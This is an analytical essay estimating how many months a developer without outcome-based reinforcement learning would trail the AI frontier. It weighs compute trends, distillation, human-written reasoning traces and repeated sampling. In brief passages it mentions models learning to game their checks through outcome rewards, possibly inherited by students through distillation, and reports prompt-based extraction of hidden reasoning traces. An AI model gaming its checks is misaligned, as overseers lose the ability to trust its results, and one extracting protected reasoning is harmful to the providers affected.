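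MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets much higher numbers. For each of several capability levels, it identifies the models that reached the level with record-low training compute and measures how fast that record fell from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels is a 16x reduction a year, and an average weighted by judgement is about 60x. Its overall forecast for the following year is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

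| Growth assumed | Effective compute, per year | Months for a 10x gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software 3x, training compute flat | 3x | 25.2 |
| Training compute 4x, no software progress | 4x | 19.9 |
| Training compute 2.5x, software 3x | 7.5x | 13.7 |
| Training compute 4x, software 3x | 12x | 11.1 |
| Training compute 4x, software 6x | 24x | 8.7 |
| Training compute 4x, software 10x | 40x | 7.5 |
| Training compute 4x, software 60x | 240x | 5.0 |

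The 60x row is the least suitable for this purpose. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how much less compute it takes over time to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Distillation from a stronger model reduces the compute needed to catch up, but the strongest developer has no stronger model to distill from. The formula requires the frontier's own rate of progress, which is probably slower.

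The 20-month row has the opposite problem. It assumes that methods and data did not improve at all, which nearly all the evidence contradicts. A 20-month lag would be reasonable only if training compute had grown much more slowly than 4x. The lag also has an upper limit of 26.7 months for a developer that was level with the frontier until o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and has not got worse since.

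### Counting reasoning training twice

The formula is easy to misuse because some of the faster growth rates already include gains from reasoning training. The 40x row, for example, combines 4x from hardware, 3x from pretraining methods, and 3.3x from everything after pretraining. The correct lag estimate depends on where that 3.3x comes from.

If it comes from something unrelated to outcome-based RL, such as better demonstrations, a developer without outcome-based RL can have it too. That developer's handicap stays at 10x while the frontier grows 40x a year, so the lag is 7.5 months.

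If all of it comes from outcome-based RL, the developer gets none of it, and its handicap grows 3.3x every year. A handicap of 10x at the end of 2024, when o1 came out, would have grown to about 110x by the end of 2026. The formula then gives 12 × ln(110) / ln(40), or 15.3 months.

It is a mistake to attribute the extra growth to reasoning training and still use 10x in the formula. The calculation then counts later improvements in reasoning toward the frontier's growth but not toward what the developer lacks, so the lag comes out half as long as it should. The 11.1-month figure avoids this by leaving post-training out of the growth rate. It is correct if reasoning training was a single improvement whose value has stayed at 10x.

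Nobody has directly tested whether the gain grows, but indirect evidence suggests it does. The newsletter essay argues that many improvements are worth more at larger scale. In one experiment it describes, switching from an older kind of network to a Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The essay also suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important at the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the gain does grow, a figure measured on early 2025 models is too low for late 2026 models.

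A growing gain also explains why the compute route and the matched pairs seem to disagree. At 12x a year, a 10x gain is worth 11 months of progress at the old pace, or 5.9 ECI points. That is close to the 6.6 points between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and to the 4.7 points between Epoch AI's two lines on the day the reasoning line begins. At the frontier's newer pace of 14.2 points a year, 5.9 points take only five months. The measurements give similar sizes for the initial jump but use different rates for the frontier's progress afterwards.

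### When progress sped up, and why

Projecting the lag from trends assumes that the steeper trend is due to reasoning training. Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, tested this assumption on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index made from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated these steps.

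On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning models. The result held when Epoch AI used only the main numbered releases of three companies, and when it adjusted for the faster pace of releases. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well. If progress was already speeding up smoothly, a developer without outcome-based RL would have sped up to some extent too, so the extended non-reasoning line is too low.

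Epoch AI also warns that the split between the two kinds of model isn't clean. Within a few months, developers began to use more RL, spend more compute on each answer and have models write out their reasoning, so we can't separate the effects of these changes using the scores. If a developer could get half of the difference in pace by letting its models think for longer, it would gain 10.3 points a year instead of 6.4, and its lag would be 12.8 months instead of 18.6. Half is probably generous, because models without reasoning training gain little from longer answers.

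A single line fitted the WeirdML scores best, indicating no speed-up, so the same method would give a lag close to zero. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would be hard to detect. The WeirdML result is still the best evidence that the 19-month lag would not apply to every kind of work, particularly as mathematics and programming dominate the other three measures.

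An earlier analysis by Epoch AI raises a more awkward problem, because it dates the speed-up to before the first reasoning model. It used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted a line with one bend to the 17 that had set records. The line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, before o1-preview came out in September. The same method put the bend in METR's time horizons in October 2024, just after o1-preview.

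The April date is weaker evidence than it looks because the method requires the two parts of the line to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. If the true history is a slow line, a jump in September 2024 and then a steeper line, the fit has to start the steep part too early to reach the height after the jump. Epoch AI's two September 2026 lines show how large this effect can be. Extended backward, the reasoning line crosses the non-reasoning one in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was on sale.

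The uneven growth in the non-reasoning models' scores is harder to explain away. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. The ten-model line averages over both periods, and its slope depends heavily on GPT-4. Without GPT-4, the slope is 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, the extended line reaches 156.3 by 3 December 2026, and the lag is 10.6 months.

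However, starting the line just after a standstill makes the later pace look faster. Epoch AI's December 2025 data also include GPT-3.5, from March 2022, with a score of 118.6. The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 is 6.3 points a year, almost exactly the slope of the ten-model line. GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 104 to 122, but it does not support the idea that 10.8 points a year is the normal pace and GPT-4 an exception.

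The imagined developer's lag depends mostly on why non-reasoning models did so well in 2024. If better data and larger training runs were responsible, a developer without outcome-based RL could have gone on improving at that pace, and 10.6 months is the better estimate. If developers were already using outcome-based RL on models that gave short answers, as DeepSeek did with V3 at the end of that year, part of the 2024 progress came from the method the developer gives up. Its pace would then be slower than 10.8 points a year, perhaps close to the 8.3 from before the bend. The companies behind most of the ten models have not published enough about their training to settle this.

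### Checking the trend against the compute figures

The growth rates offer a rough test of these slopes. Suppose that the frontier's effective compute grew 12x a year before reasoning models, and that equal multiplications of effective compute always add equal numbers of ECI points. If non-reasoning models gained 6.4 points a year from that 12x, the frontier's 14.2 points would need 12 raised to the power of 14.2 / 6.4, which is about 250x a year. Taking out 4x for hardware leaves software progress of 62x. Steeper non-reasoning lines need less:

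| Non-reasoning pace (points a year) | Basis | Score on 3 December 2026 | Months behind | Software progress needed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Epoch AI's ten models | 146.8 | 18.6 | 62x |
| 8.3 | Pace before the April 2024 bend | 150.3 | 15.7 | 17x |
| 10.8 | The ten models without GPT-4 | 156.3 | 10.6 | 7x |

(The 8.3 row starts from the ten-model line's value in February 2025.)

The 18.6-month figure requires software progress of 62x a year. That is above the newsletter essay's 80% interval and about as fast as the highest of MIRI's averages, which measures catch-up progress. The other two rows require rates that are plausible by both sources' estimates. The high rate is only weak evidence against the 18.6-month figure, because nobody has shown that the ECI rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and the 12x is also uncertain.

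The essay's guess of 10x a year implies a non-reasoning pace of about 9.6 points and a lag of about 14 months. The compute formula gives a similar lag, 15.3 months, with the same growth rates and a growing gain. The two results agree partly because both use the 10x guess. At 50x, the top of the essay's interval, the lag would be 18 months. At 3x, the frontier would not have sped up, which the ECI scores rule out unless hardware growth made up the difference.

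## How much of the lag imitation could recover

The projected lag of 19 months assumes that a developer without outcome-based RL does nothing to make up for it. If its commitment allows it to learn from other companies' reasoning models, it could probably cut the lag to 8 to 12 months by imitating the best open-weight model. With full access to the best closed model's reasoning, it might cut the lag to 5 or 6 months (own calculations, explained below). Without a model to imitate, it could pretrain for longer, which would recover perhaps one to three months, or pay people to write out their reasoning, though there is little evidence that this would help. It could also have its model attempt each question many times, which helps mainly when something can check the answers.

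### Distillation compared with direct RL

A developer distils a reasoning model by collecting its reasoning traces (the text it writes before each answer) and fine-tuning a student model to reproduce them.

DeepSeek compared this with direct RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science questions, and fine-tuned another on R1's outputs without any RL. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, converted here with a slope of 0.1 and 14.2 ECI points a year (own calculations):

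| Test | Direct RL | Distillation | Advantage of distillation (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 5.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 3.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 2.5 |

A better RL recipe can reverse this result. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics tests. One trained with DAPO, a later RL method, averaged 93.6%, while one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. Another RL-trained version, which was probably trained on questions that were too easy, averaged only 85.1%. Scores this close to the maximum are a poor measure of DAPO's lead, but the gap between the two RL models suggests that DeepSeek's comparison depended heavily on its RL recipe.

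The distilled student also stays behind its teacher, especially if it is small. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, which puts its students this far behind (own calculations, same assumptions):

| Student's parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Months behind R1 on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 3.4 and 3.6 |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 4.6 and 4.7 |
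| 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 9.7 and 8.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 19.2 and 13.5 |

The teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters in total, so a student of the same size might lose less than the three or four months in the top row.

### How many examples it takes

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples can improve a model substantially. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

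The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% with budget forcing. In budget forcing, when the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the stop marker and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model recheck its work. The teacher scored 60.0%. The full rise from 26.7% to 56.7% is worth about 11 months on this test, though it is only nine more problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, the model's score rose from 49.0% to 59.6%, which is worth 3.6 months (own calculations).

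Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces ended in a correct answer, so the student can't have gained mainly by memorising solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over training on the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave much worse results.

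Larger training sets do help when the data are better. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the data preparation at a time, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The fine-tuned model averaged 55.3% on 12 tests, against 42.9% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. Two other teams had added RL to DeepSeek's model and reached 52.9% and 51.6%. At this size, fine-tuning on better examples therefore scored slightly higher than fine-tuning on worse ones and then adding RL.

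QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 even though it scores lower on the tests, so a developer with a commitment to keep may not need the strongest model available. Such a developer might also lose very little by refusing to select examples by their outcome, because none of the methods that Guha and colleagues tried for filtering out bad answers improved the student significantly.

Developers still tend to add RL after imitation. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning on reasoning traces as competitive for smaller models, and uses models of around 32 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning left a 3-billion-parameter model brittle and wordy, with answers that sometimes never ended. Training it to match a teacher model's word probabilities made it more stable, and all three model sizes in the family then went through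 RL.

### The teacher's age and access to its traces

A student that relies on a teacher inherits the teacher's lag. As a rough guide,

student's lag = teacher's lag when it writes the traces + time until the student's release + copying loss

The copying loss is how far the student falls short of the teacher, in months of frontier progress. The table below takes three to four months for this, from the 32-billion-parameter student, and assumes two months to collect traces, train and release (own calculations):

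| Teacher | Teacher's lag | Student's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model, full traces | 0 | 5–6 |
| Best open-weight model | 3–6 | 8–12 |

The range for open-weight teachers runs from Raschka's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro to the stricter of Epoch AI's two estimates for early 2026. If the lag is the projected 19 months, an open-weight teacher would recover 7 to 11 of them. If it is the 11 months from the compute route, the teacher might recover three months or none. The calculation also assumes that the student's pretraining is good enough to use the traces.

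The closed-model row is mostly theoretical, because the companies hide their models' full reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that student models trained on exact traces of coding and security work did better than those trained on summaries. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The company now scans the model's requests to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and when a user edits an earlier message, it discards the reasoning that follows. O'Shei objects that customers need the traces to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

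Contracts are another barrier. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that providers' terms have long forbidden using model outputs to build competitors, although nobody has enforced them against smaller model builders. Some distillation is allowed, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that developers distil their own models and that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* presents open-weight models as the lawful models to distil from for a competitor that wants to comply with providers' terms.

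Imitating open-weight models depends on companies continuing to publish strong weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Alibaba as leaning towards closed releases and Meta as wavering. If new open releases stopped, the best available teacher model would fall another month behind the frontier every month.

### How much distillation shortens the open-weight lag

The same newsletter has the most useful estimate, though in compute instead of months. It estimates, on weak evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats that as an upper bound on the savings from distillation, because distillation was only part of the method.

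If effective compute at the frontier grows 12x a year, a 3x to 6x saving in compute equals 5.3 to 8.7 months of progress (own calculation). Open-weight developers would probably lose less than that if they had to stop imitating other models, since they could make up part of the difference with RL and their own synthetic data.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully, but expects DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect. At the same rate per exchange, that share would be 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens (own calculation). Epoch AI's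 newsletter estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. Interconnects and Epoch AI can both be right only if the content of the exchanges matters much more than their volume, as the s1 experiment also suggests.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. Anthropic lists disrupting it among the measures that could secure a commanding American lead by 2028, but Anthropic sells one of the models being copied. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that a stronger model's outputs are very useful for starting reasoning training but are not the main driver of Chinese progress. DW quotes a Stimson Center analyst who credits Kimi's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources. Interconnects doubts that anyone could easily measure the effect as a time gap. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports a Reuters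 review of more than 300 documents, which found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output. The review is good evidence that these organisations find the practice worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many months they save.

ByteDance may have tried to do without distilling rivals' models. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from the practice and accepted slower progress as a result. The ban's effect would be hard to isolate because ByteDance differs from its competitors in many other ways.

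### Whether copying keeps the commitment

The case for allowing imitation is that the developer never rewards its model for a result. Every update makes the model better at predicting a given text, as in pretraining, and the developer needs none of the equipment for large-scale RL. A ban on imitation would also be hard to follow when training on web data.

The argument against imitation is that the student acquires what the teacher learned from outcome rewards. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this for a simplified reasoning task, proving that a model fine-tuned on an RL-trained model's traces gets similar guarantees on how much computing it needs per answer. If the developer made its promise because outcome rewards can teach a model to game its checks, a student could pick up the same habits from the traces. Imitation also requires someone else to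 do the RL, so if every developer made the same promise, there would soon be no up-to-date models to imitate.

Copying defeats the promise if the promise is meant to control what kind of reasoning ends up in the model, but not if it covers only how the developer runs its own training.

A developer can also come close to outcome-based RL without any teacher, by having its model attempt each question many times and fine-tuning it on the attempts that succeed. Suppose that a share *q* of the attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. In its basic form, the RL update is

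direction of RL update = *q* × average direction that makes the correct attempts more probable

Fine-tuning on the correct attempts follows the same average without the factor *q*, so for a single question the first update goes in the same direction as RL's. Later updates differ because RL draws fresh attempts after each update and usually also makes failed attempts less likely.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a method in this grey area. One model is given a question and its known answer, and writes reasoning that might connect them. The developer keeps the traces that lead a second model to the right answer and fine-tunes the second model on them. All the sampling happens once, before any training. This is imitation in form, but the developer selects the traces by their outcomes, so a strict commitment would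 have to specify whether it allows such filtering.

### Human-written reasoning and more pretraining

People could write the traces instead. At about 5,000 words each, 1,000 traces would come to five million words. Experts writing 500 words an hour would need 10,000 hours in total, which a frontier developer could easily afford. A set as large as OpenThoughts would take 12 million hours (own calculations).

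Whether human traces would work as well is uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues used Gemini's traces throughout, and Guha and colleagues had R1 write new answers in their question-source tests even when a question already came with one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that students trained on a good teacher's outputs consistently beat students trained on human-generated data. One likely reason is that published solutions leave out the dead ends. In the proof about reasoning traces, their value comes from backtracking, in which the model abandons a wrong path and returns to an earlier step. Human traces would need to include failed attempts as well as the finished solution, and few existing texts include both.

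More pretraining is the simplest substitute, but a weak one. Early reasoning training added less than 20% to a model's training compute, and moving that compute into pretraining would recover at most 0.9 months at 12x growth a year. If reasoning training now took half of all training compute, moving it would double the pretraining and recover 3.3 months (own calculations). Matching the full tenfold gain would take ten times the compute, and Epoch AI warns that there isn't enough data for pretraining runs many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025.

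### Many attempts without RL

A model without RL can often solve a problem eventually if it tries enough times. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. For a model with a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose an RL-trained model can solve 60% of a test's problems, each with a 90% chance per attempt, and its base model can solve 80% of them, each with a 5% chance per attempt. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model scores 54% and the base model 4%. If one success in several attempts counts as solving a problem, the base model overtakes the RL-trained model at 28 attempts per problem, and by 128 it has solved almost all of the problems it can solve (own calculation).

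In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on six mathematics tests. The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens to hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming and visual problems, where the starting points were instruction-tuned or distilled models.

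Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the problems an RL-trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. In one training run, the share of practice problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They conclude that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. Distillation did extend that range, as R1's 7-billion-parameter student beat its base model at every number of attempts.

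*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for RL with a curriculum, which normally means practice tasks ordered by difficulty. Epoch AI, in its reply to Ord, also credits RL with adding new abilities. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL on a larger scale would eventually surpass the base model. Their conclusion is therefore much better supported for the modest training runs they examined than for the frontier models of 2026.

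### Picking the right answer, and paying for it

A high pass@*k* is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. If a programming task has good tests, a program can run them on every attempt and keep one that passes. A computer can also check mathematical proofs written in a suitable form. Using a checker this way involves no training, so it doesn't break even a strict commitment. The developer could therefore recover much of its loss in the fields where it loses most, if the user has a checker.

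Without a checker, the usual method is to sample many answers and take the most common one. This fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, sampling more answers makes the wrong one more likely to be chosen.

In practice, voting helps models without reasoning training only a little. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these AIME 2024 scores (months are own calculations with a slope of 0.1):

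| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 | Gain in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 4.2 |

R1 gains about as much from voting as the other two, so voting would barely change the lag if the leader used it too. Voting also uses compute inefficiently. On a larger set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a vote among 16 attempts barely improved that, although it used more tokens in total than R1. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that voting among up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model could not match their fine-tuned version. A model can build on its earlier work and correct mistakes within one long trace, but not across separate attempts.

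A second model can also rank the attempts. DeepSeek found that a reward model trained to score individual steps ranked them well, but wasn't worth the extra computation in large-scale RL. A preference-allowed commitment might permit training such a model on people's assessments of each step, but the model would make mistakes, and more attempts would give it more chances to pick a convincing wrong answer.

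The cost per answer grows with the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success needs 20 attempts on average, and 45 to have a 90% chance of at least one success. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, so 128 attempts could use 2.1 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 128 attempts at one problem would cost up to $21, compared with up to 16 cents for a single attempt (own calculations). Someone might pay this for an important proof, but not for everyday questions.

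### Long agent tasks

Most of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and science questions answered in a single response. Long tasks, in which a model works as an agent with software tools, are harder to learn by imitation. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (own calculation, assuming that any mistake fails the task). If it makes a mistake that its teacher never made, the traces contain no example of how to recover. Repeated attempts are also less useful, because each may take hours and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

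Yue and colleagues suggest that RL may have found so little that was new in their experiments partly because they lacked this kind of interaction. Epoch AI expects that developers that distil will need their own large-scale RL for reasoning across many environments, because a model has to learn from its own trial and error. Moonshot's exchanges with Claude targeted tool use and agentic reasoning, so it evidently thought that traces would help with such work, but it also trains with RL. The estimate of 8 to 12 months therefore applies best to short problems in mathematics, programming and science, and the lag on long agent tasks is probably longer.
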